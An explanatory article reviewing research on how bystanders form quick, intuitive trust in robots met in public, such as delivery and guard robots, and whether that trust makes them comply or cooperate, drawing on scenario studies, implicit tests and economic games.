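# Intuitive trust in robots met in public, and whether it makes people cooperate

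## Meeting a robot as a bystander

Intuitive trust in a robot is the trust people form within seconds of meeting it, based on how it looks, moves and speaks, before they know anything about its record. Researchers in human-robot interaction study it because more and more people meet robots they neither own nor operate, on pavements, in parks and at the doors of buildings. Some of these robots ask people to make room for them to pass, put out a cigarette or show what is inside a bag. Researchers don't yet know how closely intuitive trust is related to whether people comply.

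Suppose a woman arrives at an office building for an appointment, and a robot about her own height at the entrance asks to inspect her bag. She has never seen it before and does not know whether it can tell a kitchen knife from a phone charger, whether it stores pictures of what it sees, or what will happen if she says no. Two people are waiting behind her, and she opens the bag.

### Trust, compliance and cooperation

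Whether she trusted the robot depends on what "trust" means. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will act well, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) instead defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

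The two definitions are similar. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, within a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. The visitor believes that the robot handles bags carefully, feels at ease with it, intends to open her bag, and opens it. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is a little further along the chain, near the intention. Both definitions separate trust from the act, and this matters more than the choice between them, because the chain can break at any point. The visitor might feel at ease but refuse because she is late, or dislike the robot but open her bag because the people behind her are getting impatient.

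Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, so people who think a robot is good at spotting smokers may not think it is good at searching bags. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting person, beyond self-interest. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues also included the trusting person's propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust others that persists across situations.

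In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) applied all three judgements to a robot guard. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "The robot is very capable of performing its job" (ability), "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare" (benevolence) and "I like the robot's values" (integrity). The last two are odd things to say about a machine, and someone who agrees with them may be judging the robot's manner or the people who sent it. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own, as a talking guard may seem to, unlike a turnstile.

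In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust at a first meeting depends mostly on a person's general propensity to trust, until she learns something about the other party. Integrity then matters early, since people can judge it by watching and from what third parties tell them, while benevolence takes a relationship to show. Mayer and colleagues were writing about coworkers and managers, and it is a guess that the same holds for robots. If it does, the visitor's trust depends heavily on her propensity to trust and on how she saw the robot treat whoever was ahead of her in the queue.

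Compliance is doing what a robot asks or orders when one could have refused, whatever the motive, as the woman did when she opened the bag. Cooperation is broader and includes complying, helping or giving way so that the robot's task succeeds, often at some inconvenience to oneself, which can be as small as a sidestep. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) deals with delivery robots that ask pedestrians on crowded pavements to let them through. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of encounters in transit spaces, uses the term "accommodation work" for what passers-by do to keep robots moving. They clear the robots' path and adjust their own, and during the early phase of a delivery service in Tallinn, they helped robots stuck in the snow.

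### Why a bystander is not an operator

A bystander is someone who meets a robot without operating it or having chosen to use it. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) use the term "incidentally copresent person" and point out that research on human-robot interaction has mostly dealt with active users. Older research on automation also dealt mostly with users. Lee and See took their cases from pilots, ship's crews and paper-mill operators, who all had controls, training and experience with the machine.

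That history does not guarantee good judgement. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew still had a day to notice the error, while the visitor at the door has only a few seconds and cannot switch the robot off or slow it down. All she knows about its purpose is what it has just told her. She has no earlier encounters with it from which to judge how much trust it deserves, and she may never meet it again to correct a mistake.

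A bystander deals with a robot in front of other people. What they do puts pressure on her and gives her evidence about the robot. For example, she may see the man ahead of her hand over his bag and get it back. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot that turned to passers-by when it was uncertain, describes how one person's dealings with the robot often drew in others nearby.

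A bystander can't easily tell who or what is controlling a robot. An autonomous robot selects its actions using data from its sensors, without anyone steering it from moment to moment, while a remotely operated robot is directed by a person elsewhere. The two can look identical to someone nearby. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) had two research assistants secretly steer two wheeled rubbish bins around Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, using joysticks from the edge of the seating area. Researchers call this arrangement a Wizard-of-Oz study.

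Commercial machines often fall between the two. The K5, a security robot from the American company Knightscope, patrols an area by itself but sends its data to human analysts, who make the decisions. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) highlights the mostly unseen maintenance and supervision that keep service robots running. So a bystander may trust the machine, the people behind it, or both. The New Yorkers whom Bu and colleagues interviewed talked about the bins and about possible operators, deployers and the city. They wanted to know more about the deployment because what they learned would change how they treated the robots.

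### The robots people now meet

Delivery robots are probably the most familiar kind on American pavements, and anyone who passes one without having ordered from it is a bystander. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 of them in the United States by August 2026, carrying food for over 4,000 restaurants, according to *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. In December the company extended its service to three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

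Some robots in public places patrol, guide visitors or clean. Beijing had 72 robots working in 14 municipal parks in the summer of 2026, according to *72 robot 'employees' deployed across 14 Beijing parks* (Global Times, 2026). One patrol robot, 1.5 metres tall, moves among visitors to Yuyuantan Park and plays a recorded reminder when it detects behaviour such as smoking. At the Summer Palace, guide robots answer questions and remind visitors to keep order. The K5 security robot is about as tall as the Yuyuantan robot and weighs 181.5 kilograms, and Gallimore and colleagues list its bulk among the things that make people near it vulnerable.

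Driverless cars are robots too, though people seldom call them that. Waymo, the largest American operator, ran its service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator's data cited by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The passengers are users because they chose the car, while a pedestrian waiting to cross is a bystander. Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half the miles they drive, so pedestrians often meet one with nobody in it.

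### The claim and its three steps

Ohad Inbar and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineering researchers at Tel Aviv University, claim that intuitive trust is a key factor in people's willingness to cooperate with what they call peacekeeping robots in public. In this literature, the term usually means a robot guard that checks or commands civilians at a place such as an office entrance, and the robot need not be connected with the United Nations. If Inbar and Meyer are right, designers can win or lose people's cooperation in the first few seconds through the robot's greeting, build and tone.

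The claim contains three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People form a quick impression of the robot.
2. That impression amounts to trust, and it depends on cues that the robot gives.
3. People who trust the robot more cooperate with it more.

Few would dispute that people form quick impressions, but it is harder to show that these impressions amount to trust. A visitor may find a robot guard friendly without being willing to let it search her bag. Mayer and colleagues hold that a person who trusts must recognise that something could go wrong. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they call it confidence rather than trust when someone never considers an alternative. On their account, a visitor who opens her bag out of habit, as she would at an airport, shows confidence. Some of what passes for intuitive trust may be confidence in this sense.

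Only evidence about behaviour can show whether trust makes people cooperate. In Inbar and Meyer's experiments, people rated pictured and animated guards, which gives evidence about impressions and cues but not about what people would do when they met a guard at a door. For trust to be a "key determinant" of cooperation, it would have to do more than correlate with it. It would have to make a sizeable difference compared with other influences, such as hurry, fear of trouble or good manners.

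### How researchers test it

Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. People read a statement, such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation" from the study by Gallimore and colleagues, and rate their agreement, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. Several statements on the same theme make up a scale, and a person's score is the average of their answers. To check that the statements belong together, researchers compute Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 the more consistently the answers rise and fall together. Gallimore and colleagues got 0.95 for their six statements on ability and 0.76 for their six on integrity. A high alpha shows that people answer the statements consistently, but they could do that even if the statements measured liking and not trust.

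In a scenario study, people read about an encounter or see it in pictures or on video, and then give ratings. Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a video of about two minutes in which a robot checks the badges of three men. It lets two of them through. The third looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives him a final warning, then flashes a strobe light in his face. Women rated the robot as more trustworthy than men did. Researchers could not stage this encounter with strangers in the street, and a video also lets every participant see the robot do exactly the same thing. But the viewers had nothing at stake, so if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, they could only predict how willing they would be.

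A recent survey by Zeng and colleagues seems at first to support Inbar and Meyer. They showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a single picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall, with a short description of meeting it, and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Acceptance was high in both countries, at 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. The researchers then used a statistical method to infer from the answers which attitudes influence which. In this analysis, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects on acceptance in both countries, although in Germany trust affected acceptance only through other attitudes.

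This finding is limited in two ways. Accepting a cleaning robot's presence in one's city is a much smaller step than opening a bag for it. Also, Zeng and colleagues had set the method in advance to place acceptance at the end of the causal chain, so the analysis could not have shown the reverse, that people who already accept robots come to trust them.

Field research studies how people respond to a robot they did not sign up to meet. Bu and colleagues ran their robot bins on weekday afternoons over two weeks in 2022, put up no signs, and asked for consent only afterwards. They recorded 274 interactions on video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. They first analysed the interviews and the video separately, because what people say about a robot may not match how they have just behaved towards it. Field studies can still rely on what people say. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, ten participants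 told an interviewer that they trusted the robot more because of its uncertainty, and six reported no significant change.

A field experiment goes further than observation because the researcher changes one thing and compares what people do. The robot at the office door might greet visitors politely on some days and give a curt order on others, while someone counts how many open their bags. The count would measure compliance, so to learn whether trust produced it, the researcher would also have to measure trust and rule out other reasons for opening a bag.

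## Intuitive trust and deliberate trust

Someone who has just met a robot may trust it without knowing why, which makes her trust hard to measure. Intuitive trust forms quickly and relies on cues instead of the robot's record, and the person can give few reasons for it. It can also persist against contrary evidence, so the visitor at the office door might still feel at ease with the robot after a colleague tells her that it missed a knife last week.

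Deliberate trust comes from considering evidence about a robot's record, purpose and operator. The building's security manager might read the robot's test results, ask the maker how long it stores pictures, and decide to rely on the robot for handbags but not suitcases. The manager can explain that decision and should change it after a month of bad results.

The contrast comes from two-process accounts of judgement, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. On these accounts, people judge partly through fast, automatic processes that take little effort and partly through slower reasoning that occupies their attention. Lee and See made a finer division, in which trust in a machine can come from analysing how it performs, from analogy with things the person already trusts, or from feeling. Analogy doesn't fit neatly into a two-way split, because it can be quick and still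 supply a reason ("it's like the scanners at the airport"). So a case of trust may have some of the four marks and lack others.

### Disposition, swift trust, learned trust and liking

In research on machines, the counterpart to Mayer and colleagues' propensity to trust is called dispositional trust. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted the sources of variation into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the model to automated vehicles, note that culture, age and gender influence the dispositional layer. Researchers measure dispositional trust separately from trust in a particular machine. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) used twelve questions about the system that participants had just read about, six about their tendency to trust machines, and four about their tendency to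 trust people. Disposition probably contributes to intuitive trust, but it can't explain why the same person trusts one robot at first sight and not another.

Swift trust also forms quickly. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer introduced the term in 1996 for trust in temporary teams, such as film crews, whose members must work together at once without a shared history. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, applied the idea to people who meet an unfamiliar robot. Without a shared history, people rely on how clear the other party's role is, whether it seems able to fill that role, and its reputation. A member of a film crew therefore has a decent reason to trust a new camera operator, because somebody hired the operator for that job.

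A visitor might trust a robot guard in the same way, because the building's owner put it there. If so, her trust should weaken when she meets the same robot on the pavement, away from the building. If she trusts it because its rounded shape and calm voice put her at ease, her trust should persist there. Both reasons could apply at once, and a single rating of trust would not separate them.

Learned trust comes from experience with the robot. Someone who passes the same delivery robot every morning for a month can judge it by how it has behaved, and her first impression may matter less and less. In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people completed three trials with robots that behaved reliably or unreliably, then chose a robot for a fourth. An implicit test, of a kind described below, showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human, but the robots' reliability was still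 a dominant influence on trust. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* found that repeated rounds of a trust game between humans reduced people's initial bias about whom to trust.

Given these results, persistence is the least well supported of the four marks. First impressions can survive contrary evidence, and people have followed a robot in a staged emergency after seeing it fail. But first impressions often change once people get regular feedback. A bystander seldom gets such feedback, so her first impression may last only because it is never tested.

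Liking is the hardest of these to separate from intuitive trust, because a pleasant robot encourages both. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues measured liking and trust separately while people searched X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Early in the task, people relied more on the adviser they liked better. Later, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they took. A bystander's whole encounter with a robot is comparable to the early part of this task, so liking alone might produce behaviour that looks like trust, at least until something is at stake.

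### Where the first impression comes from

One explanation is that people treat machines as social actors. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are people. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) explain that this could build trust quickly because human-like features make it easier to start an interaction, so the machine feels familiar. When a robot guard greets the visitor in a calm voice, for example, she already knows how to respond.

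People also infer what a robot can do from how it looks, a tendency that Kerstin Haring and colleagues named the form-function attribution bias in 2018. Weerawardhana and colleagues saw this when they showed 46 people videos of two robots giving instructions, such as to follow the robot to a fire assembly point. One robot, TIAGo, has a roughly human upper body, and the other, a Turtlebot, is a small box on wheels. The Turtlebot's small build made some viewers doubt its ability, while TIAGo's broad shoulders reminded viewers of a policeman or a guide, although shoulders don't affect whether a robot can find the assembly point.

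Still, some viewers found the small robot cute and non-threatening and said they would comply for that reason. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, its size made it seem more benevolent but lower in ability. Making a guard robot smaller so that it seems kinder may therefore also make it seem less competent.

A third source is expectations borrowed from films and familiar devices. In Weerawardhana and colleagues' interviews, people mentioned media references, and some found an automated voice persuasive in the fire scenario partly because they knew such voices from the London Underground and their phones. Borrowing these expectations is understandable, since passengers have heard thousands of Underground announcements and have a fair idea of how accurate they are. But the accuracy of those announcements doesn't show how reliable a robot with the same voice is.

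The many reasons people gave in these interviews may not count against the third mark, because the interviewers had asked whether the robot's body, gestures and manner of speaking influenced them, and someone can give a sensible answer to that question without having used it to decide. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, concluded that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust an automated system. A safer test is whether the trust changes when the stated reason goes away. If the visitor says she trusts the robot because its maker has a good reputation, but feels just as much at ease after learning that the maker is unknown, her trust didn't depend on the maker's reputation.

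### Testing whether a judgement is intuitive

How quickly someone answers a questionnaire does not establish whether their judgement was intuitive. They may, for example, form an impression at once and then spend a minute choosing a number. Researchers have four main ways to identify intuitive judgements.

Researchers who use time pressure give some people a few seconds to answer and let others think. If both groups rate a set of robots alike, thinking added little. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, people had three seconds to rate the trustworthiness of each of 147 faces. Hurried people may answer carelessly, so researchers should check that the hurried ratings still distinguish one face or robot from another.

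Adding mental load follows the same logic. Participants hold a long number in memory while they judge, which leaves less attention for reasoning but should hardly affect an automatic impression. In a study of a robot guard, half the participants might memorise seven digits before watching the robot ask for a bag.

Very brief exposure limits what people see rather than how long they think. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed in 2006 that when people see a human face for a tenth of a second, their judgements of how trustworthy it looks agree closely with judgements made without a time limit. The method suits still pictures, but a robot's gait or spoken request takes longer than a tenth of a second to perceive, so brief exposure can test only part of what a bystander responds to.

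Inbar and Meyer's participants rated the robot guards with no time limit, so the experiments don't show whether the impressions were intuitive in the sense they claim. Common trust questionnaires also suit first meetings poorly. For one item on the scale used in *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), an experiment on pointing gestures, participants judge whether people can rely on the machine "to act consistently", which someone who met the robot five seconds ago can only guess.

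The fourth method, the implicit association test, involves no questions about trust. It measures how quickly people pair things with good or bad words. In *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025), 113 undergraduates sorted words and pictures of two army scouting robots, a tracked vehicle and the dog-like Spot. In some rounds they paired Spot with positive words and the tracked vehicle with negative ones, and in others they did the reverse. They took 877 milliseconds on average when pairing Spot with positive words and 939 when pairing it with negative ones. The researchers interpreted the difference, about a third of a standard deviation, as an unconscious preference for Spot.

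The students' scores had almost no correlation with their answers to two questionnaires about robots (0.05 and −0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). There was little reason to expect agreement, because the questionnaires were about robots in general while the test compared two particular robots. The low correlations are therefore only weak evidence that the test reached attitudes the students couldn't report. The researchers suggested that the preference might reflect a general fondness for dogs. Liking dogs is quite different from trusting a scout, and the students didn't have to rely on Spot for anything.

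Merritt and colleagues' 2013 study is better evidence, because it linked an implicit test to trust in a machine that people then used. Participants took a test of their implicit attitude to automation, reported how ready they were to trust machines in general, and searched X-ray images with an automated aid. The aid's errors varied in number and in how obvious they were. The implicit and reported attitudes did not correlate significantly. When it was unclear how well the aid was performing, people with a more favourable implicit attitude trusted it more, even after accounting for their reported readiness to trust machines.

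A bystander is nearly always in that unclear position, so the finding may well apply to her. It supports the third mark, since something the participants had not reported affected their trust. It is less helpful on the second mark, because the test measured participants' existing attitude to automation in general and so may have captured a hidden disposition instead of a response to cues from the machine in front of them.

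Other results give reason for caution about implicit tests. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between implicit and reported attitudes to robots among 53 people. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, found no correlation between the two in any of three studies outside robotics, and in the study that also measured behaviour, only the reported attitudes predicted what people did. Karpinski and Hilton suspected that the test picks up associations people have met in their surroundings, whether or not they endorse them. If so, a person who has seen many films about murderous robots could score badly on the test and still be willing to follow a robot.

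### Robot faces and an investment game

Maya Mathur and David Reichling instead looked at what people do with money. They were testing the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but find robots that are almost human creepy. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* describes their 2016 study. They collected pictures of 80 real robot faces, from plainly mechanical to nearly indistinguishable from human, and had people rate how likable each was. They repeated the test with six edited faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked.

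In the investment game, each player had a fixed sum of imaginary money for each robot and chose how much of it to send. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the robot would then decide how much to return. Players understood that doing well would earn them a real bonus. Suppose a player has 100 units and sends 60. The robot receives 180. If it returns half, the player ends up with 130, and if it returns nothing, the player has 40. Players who send money therefore make themselves slightly vulnerable in the expectation that the robot will act well, whereas they can rate a robot as friendly without taking that risk.

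Players sent less to robots in the uncanny valley, though the dip was shallower than the one for likability. The amounts also depended on the robots' facial expressions. Because players could judge the robots only by their faces, the game is good evidence that cues alone can affect trust when something is at stake. It also gives some support for separating trust from liking, since the two followed similar but not identical curves.

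iCog's *trusting the uncanny valley* distinguishes trusting a brother to repay a loan, which supposes that he could choose not to, from trusting a ladder to bear one's weight, which supposes only that it is sturdy. It objects that the game doesn't show that players credited the robots with intentions, because they may have trusted them as one trusts a ladder. The objection is fair, but the influence of facial expressions counts somewhat against it, since a smile has nothing to do with sturdiness and is more naturally read as a sign of goodwill. Still, a player might have reasoned that a company that builds a friendly face would also write a generous program.

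Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, later tested 358 people in four countries on pictures of 122 robot and 60 human faces. They again found a valley in likability, but closer to the mechanical end than the standard theory predicts. They also had people quickly sort each face as "robot" or "human" while software tracked the mouse, since a cursor that wavers between two buttons can reveal hesitation that people may not report. The faces that were hard to classify were not the most disliked. The study confirms the earlier result for liking but not the one for trust, which it didn't test because it left out the investment game. The mouse-tracking method could be adapted to a guard's request to open a bag, with one button for opening it and another for refusing.

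Research on the uncanny valley and trust is less consistent as a whole. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that many reported lower trust in uncanny machines, while others found no significant effect. Most used still images or imagined situations, and most relied on self-reported trust, which can differ from behavior. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp, people reported more trust in an adviser when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

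### Whether intuition favours cooperation

If people cooperated by instinct, a robot would get more cooperation from people in a hurry, whether or not they trusted it. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued for something close to this in 2012. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in everyday life, and they notice that selfishness would benefit them more only when they stop to think. In one of their experiments, four anonymous players each decided how much money to put into a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait.

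*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of that experiment by separate laboratories. With everyone included, the hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference.

The earlier result may be due to which players were counted. In the replication, 65.9% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the other group failed to wait. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time rule, the hurried players seemed to contribute 10.37 points more. But that compares a fast minority of one group with almost all of the other. People who had already decided to be generous may answer sooner, in which case the deadline selected cooperative people without making anyone more cooperative.

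This undermines the idea that haste by itself makes people cooperate. It does not refute Inbar and Meyer's claim that people cooperate with robots they intuitively trust, because a quick impression can equally be one of distrust. Contributing money to strangers in an anonymous game is also very different from answering a robot at a door. The lesson about method applies more directly, because researchers who hurried half the visitors to a building and counted only those who answered in time could find an increase in cooperation that the hurry had not caused.

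### Hard cases

An expert can judge at once and be right. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes software, now used in some airport scanners, that flags possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags and leaves the decision to a security officer. Imagine an officer with ten years' experience who glances at an alert and trusts it immediately. Her trust is intuitive by two of the marks, because it is fast and she can give few reasons for it.

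But it fails the second mark. She has seen thousands of alerts and learned how many of them led to anything, so what feels like a hunch is learned trust that practice has made quick. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2009 that such hunches deserve confidence only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people have had the chance to learn it. The officer meets both conditions if somebody tells her how the bag searches turned out, but the visitor at the office door meets neither, however sure she feels. If the officer moves to an airport with different software, her old hunches may be no better founded than the visitor's.

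Whether trust is intuitive or deliberate also doesn't depend on whether it is accurate. If the visitor trusts the robot at first sight and it turns out to be excellent, her trust was still intuitive, and she was lucky. The security manager might weigh the test results carefully without knowing that the maker falsified them, in which case his trust is deliberate but misplaced.

Distrust that forms slowly is harder to classify. A man on a park bench watches a patrol robot for twenty minutes and gradually becomes uneasy about it, for no reason he can name. His distrust didn't form within seconds, and by the end he has seen a little of how the robot behaves. But he hasn't weighed what he saw, and his unease may come from the way the robot turns its head. His distrust is probably best called intuitive in origin, which means that forming within seconds is typical of intuitive trust but not essential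 to it.

Deliberate trust can also be quick. A woman who reads "City Parks Department" on the side of a robot may trust it within two seconds because she trusts the department. If she stops trusting the robot when she hears that the label is a prank, her trust was deliberate because it rested on a reason.

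## Does cooperation show trust?

Researchers often measure trust by counting how many people do what a robot asks. Compliance is easy to observe, but researchers who use it to measure trust can't also test whether trust makes people comply, because that would require a separate measure of trust.

The inference from compliance to trust rests on three premises:

1. The person did what the robot asked.
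2. Doing so put something of theirs at risk, and they knew it.
3. They could have refused, and they knew it.

The researcher then concludes that the person trusted the robot. Risk and choice matter because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. People aren't making themselves vulnerable if they see no danger, or showing willingness if they see no alternative.

Inferring trust from cooperation requires a fourth premise, that the person had no reason other than trust strong enough to make them comply. This premise is the hardest to check. The first three seem to hold for the woman who opened her bag for the robot at the office door, since she complied, the robot might have kept pictures of her belongings, and nobody forced her. But she may have opened the bag only because two people were waiting behind her.

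### The fire, the identity card and the cable

Weerawardhana and colleagues devised three encounters in which researchers would normally attribute compliance to trust. In the fire scenario, an alarm sounds and a robot says, "This is not a drill. Please follow me to the assembly point." In the identity-card scenario, a robot asks for a driving licence or other ID and turns round so the person can place the ID on its back. In the cable scenario, a robot announces that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable immediately.

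The researchers ran three studies and asked participants to explain their decisions without mentioning trust. One was the video study of the human-like TIAGo and the box-like Turtlebot, in which the 46 participants saw each video only once, to keep the encounter brief. In another, 50 people online said whether they would comply with each request. They then said whether they would do so if a specialist, such as a fire marshal or a security guard, had deployed the robot. These are the shares who said they would comply:

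| Scenario | Turtlebot (video) | TIAGo (video) | Online | Online, sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Identity card | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

The fire scenario is a poor test of trust because participants saw little choice. Nearly everyone said they would follow the robot, but one typical explanation was "my only option is to follow". Another participant would rather bet that the robot belonged to the organisation than risk being in a fire. That is sensible even for someone who trusts the robot very little, because a person who doesn't know where the exit is should follow a robot that has an even chance of leading them to it. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that a similar lack of perceived choice may explain why people followed a faulty robot in a well-known staged evacuation.

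People could easily refuse in the cable scenario, but the researchers concluded that participants felt little risk. In the researchers' view, only the identity-card scenario combined risk with a real choice. Most people refused to hand over their ID and worried about what would happen to it.

The conclusion about the cable is less certain than the other two. It fits the video study, where most people agreed to unplug the cable, but 68% of the online participants refused. They may have worried about breaking something, or seen no reason to get involved. The researchers inferred how much risk people felt largely from how many complied, although they could have asked them. The identity card is still the best test of the three, partly for a statistical reason. Of the 50 online participants, 13 would comply with that request and 37 would not, whereas only 3 refused to follow the robot in the fire,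 too few to compare well with those who complied.

In the remaining study, another 50 people online rated six things the robot might say or show to persuade them. Repeating the instruction got the most top ratings for the fire and the cable. For the identity card, an explanation that the robot had picked people at random did best. The researchers took this to suggest that people want more context when they feel both risk and choice. The evidence is weak, because they found no statistically significant effect of scenario. An explanation also had a higher average rating than repetition for the cable.

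### The reasons people gave

Some participants made up a purpose for the robot. One assumed it was checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the office, although it had only asked for ID. The researchers speculated that people invented such stories to justify a decision they wanted to make or had already made. Another participant was reminded of the robots in *Star Wars* and felt "ready to listen to this guy". Others said they would have been more willing to cooperate if they had already known from a sign or an email that robots worked in the building.

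These answers show that people can comply for reasons other than trust, but they don't show that trust was absent. Someone who says she had no alternative may also have trusted the robot, and a few participants brought up trust without being asked. The studies by Weerawardhana and colleagues give reason to doubt that compliance shows trust, but they don't establish how much trust contributed, because they did not measure it with a questionnaire.

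The specialist in the online study is a guarantor, the person or organisation that answers for a robot's conduct. Weerawardhana and colleagues write that, in every scenario, naming a guarantor persuaded more than 20% of the people who had refused. But their table shows a net drop in refusals of only 16% for the identity card (from 37 people to 31) and 18% for the cable (from 34 to 28). The drop exceeded 20% only in the fire, where refusals fell from three people to two.

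A guarantor also makes it harder to tell whom people trust. When participants rated four qualities in a guarantor, specialising in the task had the highest average in all three scenarios, ahead of reputation, reliability and being non-profit. Someone who hands over a licence because a security guard sent the robot is trusting the guard, and might do so without trusting the robot itself. The assurance can also raise doubts. One participant said it would give them more confidence but added that "the robot could be lying".

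### Trusting a machine without cooperating

People can also trust a machine but still not cooperate with it. Most of the evidence comes from economic games played for real money, in which players choose between a shared benefit and a private one.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they pass each other safely. If only one slows down, the other saves time at that driver's expense. If both push on, both have to stop.

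In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 70 points each and two who defect get 30 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each point was worth two American cents. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so someone who cooperates usually expects the other player to cooperate too and is willing to give up 30 points in return.

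In their trust game, the first player can either end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either shares, so that both get 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. If the first player thinks the second will share with probability *p*, letting them decide is worth 70*p* points on average. That is more than the safe 30 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%, so the first player's move is a fair sign of trust. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so their move shows only whether they return the favour.

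People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial than with a human one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with another person or a learning program. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest, so they could separate the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what players believed it was.

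People cooperated slightly more with the program than with humans, 46% of the time compared with 41%. But when they knew it was a program, they cooperated about ten percentage points less. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the program like a human, but this made practically no difference.

What players believed about their partner had no significant effect in the first round. The penalty appeared in the second, after they had seen one move. If people distrusted machines on sight, they should have cooperated less from the start, so the penalty may have more to do with how people respond to a machine's behaviour. But Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected their partner to do, so they couldn't tell distrust from a willingness to take advantage.

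Karpus, Krüger and colleagues recruited players online in the United States to play a single round with a human or an AI, and asked them to predict what their partner would do. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The table also includes two other games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, which are explained below.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
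|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Players expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human, and first players in the trust game took the risk about equally often. The large difference was among second players, who shared with a human 75% of the time but with an AI only 34% of the time, even though they no longer faced any risk. Karpus and colleagues call this "algorithm exploitation": people take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person.

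People seem to exploit machines for gain rather than for the pleasure of beating them. In the game Stag Hunt, they cooperated with an AI nearly as often as with a human. Two players who cooperate in this game get 100 points each, while a player who defects always gets 50. Defecting against a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing, but the defector also gets 50 points less than by cooperating.

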